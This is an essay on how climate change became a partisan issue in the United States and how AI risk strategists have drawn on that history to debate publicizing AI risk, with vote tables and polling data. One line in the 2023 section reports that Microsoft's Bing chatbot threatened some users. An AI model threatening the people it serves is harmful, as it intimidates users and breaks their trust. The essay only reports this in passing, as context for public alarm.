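# Climate Change Politics as a Model and a Warning for Publicizing AI Risk

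## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

Climate change politics in the United States is the dispute over whether, and how much, government should limit the gases that warm the planet, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and natural gas. Most Democrats in Congress now favor federal limits and most Republicans oppose them. Since at least 2013, people who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, have used this history to argue about taking their own warning to the public. Some of them think publicity set the parties against each other over climate and stalled policy. Others think climate policy progressed because of a loud public movement. Both camps are making claims about a fairly short period, from 1988, when the warning spread beyond scientific journals, to 2010, when a bill to cap American emissions failed in the Senate.

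### Scientists raise the alarm, 1988

In early 1988, scientists still discussed climate change mainly among themselves, according to *Global Warming Twenty Years Later* (2008), a briefing by the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming. On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources.

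In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, Hansen (1988) concluded that the earth was warmer than at any time in about 100 years of instrumental measurements, and that the warming was large enough to attribute to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". His computer simulations indicated that the effect was already large enough to change the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves.

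The 99 percent figure that people remember from that day was Hansen's confidence that the world was in "a real warming trend". Temperatures had risen about 0.4 degrees Celsius above their 1950–1980 average, and he put the probability of a chance warming of that size at about 1 percent. His case for the cause was separate and rested on the match between the observed warming and what greenhouse models predicted, in size and partly in pattern (the stratosphere seemed to be cooling while the ground warmed). He told the senators that the finer signals were "at best just beginning to emerge" and that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. Later accounts left out most of this hedging. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* described him as "99 percent certain" that pollution was already warming the earth and causing droughts and heat waves.

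Staff of Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, also planned the hearing to attract publicity. They looked for a date when Washington would be very hot because, as one aide told Grist for *A climate hero*, people might then be thinking about the climate. The temperature that day reached 101 degrees Fahrenheit, and 15 television cameras were there. The staff wanted to raise the issue's *salience*, political scientists' term for how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. A voter can believe in global warming for decades and still choose candidates based on taxes every time. Advocates attended too. In *Testimony of Dr. Michael Oppenheimer*, Oppenheimer (1988) introduced himself to the same committee as an atmospheric physicist with the Environmental Defense Fund, a private nonprofit group.

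Within weeks, as Columbia Magazine recounts, several members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. This is *politicization*, an issue's move from experts and officials into open political contest. It can happen without the parties dividing, and in 1988 they competed for the issue. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, told a crowd on the shore of Lake Erie that he would convene a global conference on the environment, with warming on the agenda. He also said, in a line E&E News quotes, that people who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect had forgotten "the 'White House effect'". His Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, ridiculed the "election-year conversion", as Deseret News reported in *Bush takes to environmental road*. The candidates were competing for *issue ownership*, voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other,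 and Dukakis was trying to keep Bush from gaining voters' trust on the environment.

Also in 1988, two United Nations bodies, the Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to give policymakers regular assessments of what scientists know. The UN General Assembly endorsed the panel on December 6 and, by the IPCC's own account, asked it to review the science and to recommend possible responses and elements for a future treaty. After the panel published its first report in 1990, the General Assembly noted the findings and decided that same year to open treaty negotiations, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023).

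### A treaty without targets, 1989–1992

In office, Bush was much more hesitant than he had been at Lake Erie. His chief of staff, John Sununu, doubted the science and ran rudimentary climate models of his own. In 1989 Hansen complained that the White House budget office had toned down his conclusions before they reached a Senate committee under Al Gore, then a Tennessee Democrat in the Senate. Jerry Taylor, a former climate skeptic who later tried to persuade conservatives that the danger was real, told E&E News that the Republican Party was torn in those years and that "this issue could have gone either way".

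President George H. W. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro on June 12, 1992. The Senate consented on October 7, and Bush completed ratification on October 13. This made the United States the first industrialized nation to ratify the convention, as Bush (1992) pointed out in *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification*. The convention committed countries to inventory their emissions and draw up national programs, but it set no binding limits on emissions.

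That omission is why both parties could vote for the treaty. In the debate, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1992), Mitch McConnell of Kentucky praised the president's "firm stand against targets and timetables" and said there was no conclusive evidence of significant long-term warming. Three other Republicans, Trent Lott, Alan Simpson and Larry Craig, also backed the treaty because it did not bind the country to any level of emissions. Claiborne Pell, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, backed it as a first step and wanted talks on targets to begin at once. Joe Biden voted for it "with mixed emotions" and called it "only a faint call to global action". Nobody asked for a recorded vote, and the treaty passed by a standing vote with two-thirds of those present in favor and no tally recorded.

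The arguments in the later party dispute, including doubts about the science, were already present in 1992. Senators were able to postpone the dispute because the climate treaty required little.

### Ninety-five to nothing, 1997

By 1997 negotiators were preparing a second agreement, to be signed in Kyoto, Japan, that would set binding limits for developed countries only. On July 25 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The senators advised President Bill Clinton not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or any that bound developed countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. In the preamble, printed in U.S. Congress' *Congressional Bills 105th Congress*, they objected that the negotiating terms exempted all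 developing countries from new commitments.

The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) shows that John Kerry and Joe Biden voted yes, as did James Inhofe of Oklahoma, who later became the Senate's best-known denier of man-made warming. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 205* lists 54 Republicans and 41 Democrats in favor.

The two sponsors disagreed about whether climate change was a problem. In the debate (Congressional Record, 1997), Hagel called the scientific data "inconclusive, even contradictory". He cited an estimate from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, that the treaty would eliminate 1.25 to 1.5 million jobs. Byrd said that he was no scientist, but that the link between emissions and warming was firm enough "to justify our taking some action and taking it now". He objected that a treaty without China would fail, and he wanted China's commitments to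 start immediately. He acknowledged that his cosponsors might hold differing views of the treaty.

The senators in the 95–0 vote shared a worry about cost and fairness with unions and manufacturers. Their vote therefore didn't show bipartisan support for climate action, and reading it as bipartisan rejection would be nearly as wrong. Negotiators concluded the Kyoto Protocol on December 11, 1997, according to Byrd's remarks to the Senate in the Congressional Record's *Global Climate Change* (1998). The protocol left developing countries without binding limits. Clinton signed it in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush then withdrew from the negotiations, according to the *Congressional Digest*'s introduction to his speech, Bush (2005), *Global Climate Change*.

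### The parties separate, 2001–2010

Pollsters can track a division among voters with the *party gap*, which is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who do. If 70 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans call warming a serious threat, the gap is 25 points. The actual gap over the threat of climate change was about 25 points in 2001 and had doubled by 2010, according to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013).

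The parties in Congress were far apart before then. On October 30, 2003, the Senate voted 55–43 against a plan by Republican John McCain and Democrat Joe Lieberman to control greenhouse gas emissions. Republicans opposed it 45 to 6 and Democrats favored it 36 to 10, according to AIP's *Senate Roll Call Vote on Greenhouse Gases Control Amendment* (2003). McCain was cheerful about losing. "You can only win by marshaling public opinion," he said in a statement (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Casts Historic Vote on McCain-Lieberman Global Warming Bill*, 2003).

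For a while it looked as if he might be right. In June 2005 the Senate endorsed mandatory limits for the first time, in a nonbinding resolution by Jeff Bingaman, a Democrat, and Arlen Specter, a Republican. On the recorded vote, 53 senators sided with limits and 44 against, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Global Warming* (2005). Republicans held 55 seats at the time, so at least eight Republicans must have sided with limits.

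*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary built around Gore's slide lecture on warming, opened in 2006, and in 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC, the scientists' own panel. The most famous person warning about the climate was now a Democrat who had been Clinton's vice president and had lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush. Senators had already divided in the 2003 roll call, so the film cannot have started their division, though many people date the partisan quarrel from this point. The film may well have widened the division among voters.

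The next Republican nominee still ran on the issue. In May 2008, in *Remarks at the Vestas Training Facility in Portland, Oregon*, McCain (2008) promised a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit, and companies that cut more than they must can sell their spare permits to companies that cut less. McCain pointed out that the method had already worked against acid rain. He wanted emissions back at 1990 levels by 2020 and at least 60 percent below them by 2050. *McCain's climate triangulation*, in The Christian Science Monitor, noted that Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, then competing for the Democratic nomination, proposed cap-and-trade with deeper cuts. McCain's speech was a *party cue*, a signal from a party's leaders about which side its voters should take. Republican voters who looked to him for guidance learned that capping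 carbon was an acceptable Republican position.

By 2009, Congress was split over climate policy largely along party lines. On June 26, the House passed the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its two Democratic sponsors, by 219 to 212. The bill would have cut emissions 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. Eight Republicans voted yes and 168 voted no, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*. Where a district got its electricity still influenced some votes. The 44 Democrats who voted no came largely from farm and coal regions, and the eight Republicans who voted yes came mostly from coastal states, Inside Climate News reported in *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009).

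| Vote | A yes meant | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) | Democratic yes share minus Republican yes share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Byrd-Hagel, Senate, 1997 | Conditions on any treaty | 54–0 | 41–0 | 0 points |
| McCain-Lieberman, Senate, 2003 | Controls on emissions | 6–45 | 36–10 | 66 points |
| Waxman-Markey, House, 2009 | A cap on emissions | 8–168 | 211–44 | 78 points |

The three votes were on different questions in different chambers, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, the gap between the parties was 66 points among senators in 2003, compared with about 25 points among the public two years earlier. This fits the usual description of *partisan polarization*, in which the parties move to opposite sides of an issue and their voters follow.

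The Senate never voted on a companion to Waxman-Markey, and its Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 because they lacked the votes. The best-known analysis of the failure is *Naming the Problem* (2013), in which the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol examined why cap-and-trade failed in the same Congress that passed health care reform. The main force behind the bill was the United States Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of companies and environmental groups. According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), Skocpol argued that the coalition focused on deal-making in Congress and neglected its political base. Its business members were supposed to bring in Republican votes to make up for the Democrats from fossil-fuel states who would reliably vote no. But the coalition did not see that the Republican Party had been working since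 about 2006 to keep its politicians away from any such compromise, Skocpol said in WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013). Even McCain had taken to what Legal Planet called "duck and cover". Legal Planet also cautioned that most legislation fails in the American system whether or not the parties are polarized.

This history does not establish why the parties separated on climate. Possible causes include Gore's prominence, the rising cost of proposed bills, and the industry money spent promoting doubt. The split may also have been part of a broader polarization. In *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization*, Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue that Americans who polarized did so across whole sets of issues rather than one issue at a time. If they are right, some of the gap on climate would have opened even if someone other than Gore had made the film.

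### Why the story caught the attention of people worried about AI

Most AI risk strategists, the researchers, writers and organizers who argued over how to reduce that risk, were outsiders to climate politics. Many of them wrote on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2013, less than three years after the Senate climate bill failed, they had a warning that few people outside their own circles took seriously. The danger seemed to be decades away, and experts had noticed it before there was anything for the public to see. It would come from a technology that made money for its builders and was useful to nearly everyone else, so any remedy would probably mean asking governments to restrain a profitable industry before the harm arrived.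 Climate scientists had been in roughly the same position in 1988.

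## What AI risk strategists argued from the climate case

Many strategists looked at what happened to climate policy after 1988 and concluded that they should keep their own warning away from the general public, at least for a while. Nobody seems to have written the reasoning out in full. Pieced together from forum posts, comments and essays, it has four premises:

1. Publicity about a danger leads party leaders to take sides on it.
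2. Once the parties have taken sides, policy on the issue stalls.
3. AI risk would follow the same path as climate change.
4. In the meantime, quieter work with researchers, companies and officials can reduce the risk.

If all four are true, a public campaign about AI risk would be a mistake. The last one is easy to forget. Even if publicity ends in a standoff between the parties, keeping quiet is better only if the people who keep quiet get something done. The argument also depends on whether every kind of publicity divides the parties. If only some kinds do, strategists can look for one that doesn't, instead of having to choose between silence and a partisan fight.

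### Mercury and carbon, 2013

Strategists were already making parts of this argument in 2013, in a LessWrong thread called *MIRI strategy*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that was then working on the mathematics of an AI that would be safe for humanity. The opening poster wanted MIRI's top priority to be a pamphlet or video for the general public, reasoning that a convincing warning can reach a million people, while a mathematical result adds one more theorem.

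Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that the institute had once tried a four-page pamphlet and "it accomplished nothing". He guessed that a charity digging wells in Africa might win over five useful people by handing out 1,000 pamphlets, and that MIRI would need about 100,000. Another participant wanted MIRI to concentrate on senior academics, because junior researchers risked their careers if they worked on AI risk without senior backing.

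A commenter in the same thread went further, arguing that publicity would do harm, and compared two pollutants. In Barack Obama's first term, the Environmental Protection Agency did well at limiting mercury and badly at limiting carbon dioxide. The commenter wrote that carbon was a charged political issue and mercury wasn't, and that letter-writing hadn't won the mercury rules. This example is weak support for a strategy. Mercury policy may not have been as free of conflict as the commenter assumed. Cost is also an obvious alternative explanation, since a coal plant can filter mercury out of its smoke and keep burning coal, whereas a serious limit on carbon threatens its use of coal.

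Someone else in the thread doubted that the climate campaign had failed. This commenter conceded that millions of unqualified people argue about the climate, but asked whether less public awareness would have been better, and whether anyone would then have invested as much in alternative energy. The argument contradicts premise 2, that a divided issue stalls, and it depends on a comparison with a less aware world that nobody could observe. Those wary of publicity had no better evidence. One participant expected it to go badly, but called the grounds for that view "subjective and anecdotal". Another feared that an overreaction followed by a backlash would leave efforts to reduce AI risk worse off than when the issue was obscure.

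The commenter who brought up mercury also thought there was plenty of time. They considered thirty years a reasonable planning horizon and recalled that the median LessWrong forecast put superhuman AI after 2100. Quiet work (premise 4) looks much more attractive to someone who expects it to have decades to produce results.

### Too early to ask for anything, 2017–2020

Four years later the usual advice was still to hold back, but for a different reason. In *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* (August 2017), the blogger Zach Freitas-Groff reported the replies he got when he asked whether AI safety needed public outreach. Most people in the field thought that only research was useful so far, and that even approaches to elites should wait. They argued that nobody knew how to make an advanced AI safe, so there was nothing to ask the public to support, and that regulation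 might restrict careful developers and leave development to careless ones. Climate change was already happening, whereas nearly all the dangers of AI were in the future, so they saw working on AI safety in 2017 as "like working on climate change in 1900".

This advice doesn't depend on the parties splitting, and it stops applying once the danger is near and there are measures to ask for. In the 2026 essay *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren suspects that AI safety and climate change are now primarily policy problems, held back more by a lack of political will than of technical solutions.

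Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought some things were already worth asking for, such as coordination among the main developers and rules on autonomous weapons. He also denied that publicity must divide the parties (premise 1). He wrote that careful and friendly outreach need not polarize anyone, that "only confrontational outreach" would, and that the benefits could outweigh some polarization.

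The climate record gives him some support. The alarm in 1988 was loud, and it led both presidential candidates to compete for the issue. But that competition did not last once senators had to vote on limits. In the 2003 vote on the McCain-Lieberman bill, the parties were 66 points apart, and a different tone probably would not have made the bill cheaper for a coal state.

Andrew Yang, a Democrat who had campaigned on the threat of automation, left the presidential race in February 2020. Just afterwards, a LessWrong commenter described how the parties could split over AI safety without any confrontation. The commenter suggested that the parties tend to take opposite stances, so if one adopts AI safety, the other will oppose it. Had Yang won the nomination, Donald Trump might have taken the contrary view of AI, and his voters would have learned from him to doubt the risk. The other person in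 the exchange thought the deeper cause was that parties are coalitions whose members back each other's demands, so a group that joins one coalition for support pushes its opponents toward the other.

The commenter did not claim that the "opposite stances" model was a good one, and the 1988 presidential race is a counterexample. The coalition version fits the later history better. It predicts a split once there is an organized opponent with something to lose, and in 2020 the two commenters could not agree whether AI risk had one. One pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly embraced the concern, where oil companies had fought it. The other replied that the companies had perhaps co-opted the optimists and cowed the pessimists into silence. (Seth Baum, a risk researcher, had already warned in 2018 that people might promote doubt about AI risk for political ends, as others had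 done with climate.)

### The fossil fuel community, 2022

In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander used the climate comparison to argue for staying on good terms with AI companies. He opened his essay, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, by joking that AI safety works as if Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one big fossil fuel community and went to the same parties. Two of the biggest safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI risk had helped to found or fund several of the leading companies. Alexander asked why these people, if they really believed the technology could end the world, didn't treat its builders the way environmentalists treat oil companies.

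He answered that a campaign of shame would do the most harm to the wrong companies, those most capable of feeling ashamed, which he then took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their employees quit, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He illustrated the choice with invented dates, asking whether people would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2040 or Facebook did in 2044. Government regulation could slow all the American companies together, but then the choice might be between OpenAI in 2040 and China in 2048.

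The campaign would also alienate the movement's allies. The companies paid for safety teams, gave them access to the newest models and were willing to discuss common safety policies. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or mildly sympathetic. If safety advocates tried to stop AI research, those researchers might come to see them as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Alexander concluded that there was little reason to turn against the companies.

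This argument does not depend on a partisan split over AI, because the harm it describes is to relations with the industry. It does assume that the delay would be short. Alexander acknowledged that if the real dates were 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of safety research might change the answer.

AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from a group that researches the future of AI, gave a less flattering explanation of why safety researchers and AI developers got along. It argued that both want a technological utopia and think AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person across most tasks) is the best tool for building one. They mainly disagree about how hard AGI will be to make safe. Environmentalists are more varied. Some want less economic activity, some want abundant energy from other sources, and some accept fossil fuels and try to clean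 them up. The reply compared safety researchers to the people who scrub sulfur out of coal smoke. It called for more counterparts to the advocates of alternative energy, meaning people who would pursue long life or space travel without accepting that AGI is inevitable. If AI Impacts is right, Alexander's alliance is much more useful to people who want AGI built carefully than to people who don't want it built.

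Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, took on the strategy itself. She began with the race. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better move. Grace added a 50 percent chance that if anybody builds, everybody loses ten units, with the old rules applying if they survive. The average payoffs to you then come out like this:

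| | The other side holds back | The other side builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

Each side should now build only if the other is building too. If the chance of disaster is high enough, neither should ever build, and if it is very low, the game becomes an arms race again. Grace invented the numbers, so the game can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. But it shows that "somebody worse will get there first" is an incomplete argument for racing, because the right choice also depends on the size of the danger and on what the other side can be persuaded to do.

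Grace also objected to calling a push for caution a betrayal of friends. AI researchers don't want to destroy the world, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. If companies might retaliate against safety advocates, she thought people should describe that as a reason to fear the companies. Besides, only the safety community could commit such a betrayal, and many people outside it have a stake in the matter and could campaign.

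She thought the public would be easy to persuade, too. She said she wasn't confident of this, and her evidence was conversations with Uber drivers and a makeup artist who was already worried. Her case leaves open what would happen if the people who listened were mostly from one party.

Events soon made Alexander's alliance look worse. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, a former climate activist who had organized a protest outside Exxon's offices complained that the front-runners in the feared race to AGI were all "AI Safety companies". OpenAI's ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into the field. If the careful companies were setting the pace, protecting their lead was no longer clearly the safe option.

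### The turn to publicity, 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that threatened some users, and newspapers covered it heavily. Strategists had been debating whether to raise the alarm, but now the public was already partly alarmed. The strategists responded in at least three ways, each drawing a different lesson from climate politics.

*AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023), a LessWrong post, welcomed AI scares as opportunities that advocates could easily waste. Citing a 2013 study by the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, it noted that half of the American public grew more skeptical of man-made warming while the evidence and expert opinion were converging. Beliefs about AI were still weak and did not yet follow party lines, the post argued, so advocates had a chance to do better. It advised them to show respect, give people time to think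 and avoid overstating their certainty, since announcing a 99 percent chance of doom would mostly convince busy listeners that the speaker is crazy.

The post says the reasons for the climate shift are unclear, but its best guess is that people lean toward beliefs their friends will reward. That guess is somewhat at odds with the post's advice. If people believe what their group believes, a polite messenger from another group may persuade them no better than a rude one, and it matters more which group claims the issue first.

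In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2023) argued that AI safety advocates should copy what works for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". He asked readers to imagine that they were already convinced of the dangers of climate change in 1970, with no workable plan and many good reasons to think the world would never cooperate. "The correct move was activism," he wrote. In his view, politely asking AI companies to be careful had worked about as well as politely asking Exxon to stop drilling. He hated seeing activists throw soup at a van Gogh, but he came to think that a cause needs some people who behave as if the emergency is real. In a footnote he ruled out violence, which he said always backfires.

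Hoel denied that a noisy, contested issue makes no progress (premise 2). He cited forecasts of warming, which had come down as countries acted together, and he would have accepted a D grade on the same scale for AI. A week later, in *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, he added that only a handful of teams could build the most advanced systems, which made those teams "a very small target" for pressure. He argued that people already restrict energy use for the sake of the climate, although the incentives to use energy are stronger than the incentives to build AI. He expected AI-written junk on the internet to annoy people the way a polluted river does.

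Alexander and Hoel started from roughly the same fact, that a few companies led the field, but drew opposite conclusions, and neither considered the political parties. Alexander worried about the companies just behind the leaders, while Hoel thought hardly anyone else could afford to compete.

*To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023) also took climate as a model, but for patient work over decades. In 1975, solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they did in 2023, and hardly anyone could have imagined carmakers giving up the gasoline engine. Over the following decades, advocates built organizations, got to know politicians and their staff, and gradually made it normal to discuss ending emissions. When Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, those organizations had well-designed provisions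 ready. The essay recommended that people worried about AI do the same, welcome allies with other concerns about the technology, and present the problem as solvable.

Democrats passed that law without a single Republican vote, so a party split does not always stall policy, at least while the party that cares about the issue holds power. One reader of the essay objected that everything good in climate policy had come from anonymous officials approving subsidies, and that visible politics had only done harm. This is another argument for quiet work, this time based on climate policy itself, but the largest climate subsidies in American history passed after an open fight in Congress.

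### Whose fault was the climate split? 2024–2026

Until then, the strategists had mostly cited the climate case from memory. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, studied its history to learn how AI safety could avoid becoming partisan, and posted his findings in four parts in May 2024. In *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, Heninger (2024) argued that the partisan split only feels inevitable in hindsight, which weakens the claim that publicity must divide the parties. But he agreed with the cautious camp that a divided issue stalls. In *Was Partisanship Good for the Environmental Movement?*, Heninger (2024) found that as partisanship rose, public support stayed flat or fell, Congress passed fewer major environmental laws, and executive policy swung back and forth.

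*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written in the style of a conference referee's report, found "some critical flaws" in Heninger's study and would have recommended rejecting it. Other readers thought it strange to discuss the conduct of environmental groups at such length when the fossil fuel industry had lobbied so heavily. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, Heninger agreed that the companies and conservative think tanks were more to blame. He concentrated on the activists because their conduct is what other activists can copy or avoid, and he warned against learning too much from one case.

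The objection still matters. If a *counter-campaign* (an organized effort by an industry and its allies to prevent or weaken regulation) mainly caused the climate split, then a split could happen even if activists behaved perfectly.

Other LessWrong commenters challenged the analogy more directly. One said that people were treating two separate claims as obvious: that polarization is why climate change remains unsolved, and that AI safety would suffer in the same way. Both claims relied heavily on American domestic politics. Another called avoiding polarization a fool's game, since polarization brings half the population over to your side and you might win after the next piece of news. A third expected AI to become partisan by about 2028 whatever advocates did, because voters would care about it more. This commenter advised delaying that shift and passing bills through the "Secret Congress",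 a nickname for bipartisan lawmaking that happens while the public isn't paying attention.

Quiet work by insiders has a mixed record. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, credits insiders with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. By the time the article came out, the Trump administration had rescinded the order and the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act. Heninger had described this kind of reversal as a cost of partisanship, but insiders had won the order without a mass movement.

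Felix de Simone, an organizer at the protest group PauseAI US who started out in environmental policy, told Transformer he drew two lessons from climate. He said campaigners should never let an industry set the story, given what Exxon had done. He also said that climate had become polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners "need to avoid this outcome at all costs". PauseAI US accepts people with many different worries about AI, provided they support its proposals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, said climate groups could use very different tactics because they shared one aim, to slow and reverse warming. She wasn't sure that striking screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and people worried about extinction could find a similar shared aim.

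The writer Anton Leicht opposed trying to build a mass movement because he thought it would fall for crude slogans and promote bad policy. Minh Nguyen, another former climate activist, feared that passionate people with a poor understanding of the problem would swamp the safety researchers. Both defended quiet work out of concern for quality, so they would presumably object to a fully bipartisan movement too.

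*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) is the most developed proposal for publicizing AI risk without repeating the split over climate change. It opens with an astronomer who has found an asteroid heading for Earth but keeps posting about zoning reform, which would reasonably make people wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay accepts that AI safety has to be political, since it involves asking governments to regulate some of the richest companies in the world, but argues that advocates should drop every other cause in public.

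The essay warns that a message with universal appeal would not be enough to keep AI risk bipartisan, because climate change had one and still became partisan. Climate solutions threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars making the issue look left-wing. The solutions also resembled things the left already wanted, and activists reinforced that impression by commenting on other controversies. The essay therefore calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It recommends that safety organizations stay formally nonpartisan, that public figures keep their other opinions to themselves, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

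These precautions are sensible, but according to the essay, an industry with billions at stake did much of the damage, and a disciplined activist can't do much about that. One reader replied that the real mistake had been trying to stay clear of the left, because without a left-wing suspicion of profit, too many safety-minded people had taken jobs at AI companies. The essay's defender answered that Republicans held power, that several prominent ones were worried about AI, and that much of the left regarded the technology as a scam. Someone else doubted that the issue had to divide left from right, and thought it might divide nationalists from internationalists instead.

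*Notes from the other existential risk* (2026) is by a writer who has spent most of a career trying to get people and businesses to care about warming. One of its five lessons is about deadlines: campaigners let people come to see the 1.5 degrees Celsius target as a cliff edge, so when 2024 became the first full year above it, they had to explain that they hadn't lost. Another is about China, which the movement had treated as a wrecker and which now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. That is at least a reason to be careful with the step about China in Alexander's argument.

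The climate lesson most relevant to publicity is that floods and heat waves did not produce action in proportion to the problem. The essay borrows Roman Krznaric's idea that rapid change requires a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas at the same time. Climate had plenty of crises and ideas but for a long time no strong movement, and AI policy now seems to be in the same position. The essay also lists differences between the two problems, such as how few companies build advanced AI. It recommends starting with what people already worry about. In an Anthropic survey, 64 percent named job loss and 27 percent named rogue AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) likewise treats jobs and fairness as a way to get extinction onto the agenda.

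*The current AI strategic landscape*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a lifelong campaigner on inequality and emissions, is less hopeful about using climate politics as a model. It describes AI as the same fight, with experts and ordinary people against companies and governments, and says that progress in such fights is slow at best. It also predicts that AI will "almost inevitably" become a left-right issue.

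### Four recommendations

Strategists who drew on the climate case ended up giving four kinds of advice.

| Advice | Who gave it | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay quiet and work with insiders | Muehlhauser and the mercury commenter in *MIRI strategy*; Alexander; Leicht | Insiders get results that last, and companies stay friendly |
| Wait for a better moment | The people who answered Freitas-Groff; the "Secret Congress" commenter | The moment comes before the danger does |
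| Go public across party lines | Freitas-Groff himself; *AI scares and changing public beliefs*; Heninger; *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*; de Simone | Advocates' own conduct affects whether the parties split |
| Mobilize loudly | The opening poster in *MIRI strategy*; Hoel; with a gentler message, *Notes from the other existential risk* | Public pressure produces policy even if the parties split |

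Grace's position is closest to that of the people who would mobilize, though she mainly asked strategists to stop dismissing the idea. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* combines public persuasion with years of patient work among officials, and doesn't fit neatly into any row.

Waiting has become harder to recommend because the publicity has already started. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive to warn the public about superintelligent AI through sponsored posts and online influencers. The drive included an eight-week fellowship for video creators, some of them former climate activists, who had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish, who is also trying to warn the public, appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders. The video gave the warning a large audience, but it also gave viewers the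 kind of party cue that worried the LessWrong commenter who wrote about Yang.

Congdon (2025), in *An Inconvenient Truth*, regretted that AI risk had not yet had a moment like the release of Gore's film. A strategist who blames Gore for the partisan split over climate would be relieved. These views of the film's effect conflict, and polls and news archives from before and after its 2006 release could be used to test them.

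## Opinion polls and news archives: what drove the climate split

Gallup first asked Americans how much they worried about global warming in 1989, the year after Hansen's testimony, so its polls cover the years before and after Gore's film. If publicity alone divided the parties, their voters should have started to divide early. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. In the 1990 poll, she found almost no difference between Democrats, independents and Republicans in how much they worried about warming or five other environmental problems, such as air pollution and the loss of rainforests.

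Perhaps the publicity hadn't reached enough people yet. The share of Americans who told Gallup that they didn't understand global warming at all fell from 22 percent in 1992 to 3 percent in 2010. But in 1998, just after the fight over Kyoto, Democrats and Republicans were still equally likely to say that warming had begun. Guber cites one early sign of a split, from polls that Jon Krosnick and his colleagues conducted before and after the Kyoto negotiations. They found that opinion was steady overall, but that some voters were starting to divide as they followed the leaders they trusted.

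### The party gap from 1998 to 2026

The table shows the percentage of each party's voters who said the effects of global warming had already begun. The 1998 figures are from Guber, the 2001 to 2010 figures are from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011), and the 2026 figures are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The gaps for 2001 to 2010 use unrounded percentages.

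| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 point |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 points |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points |

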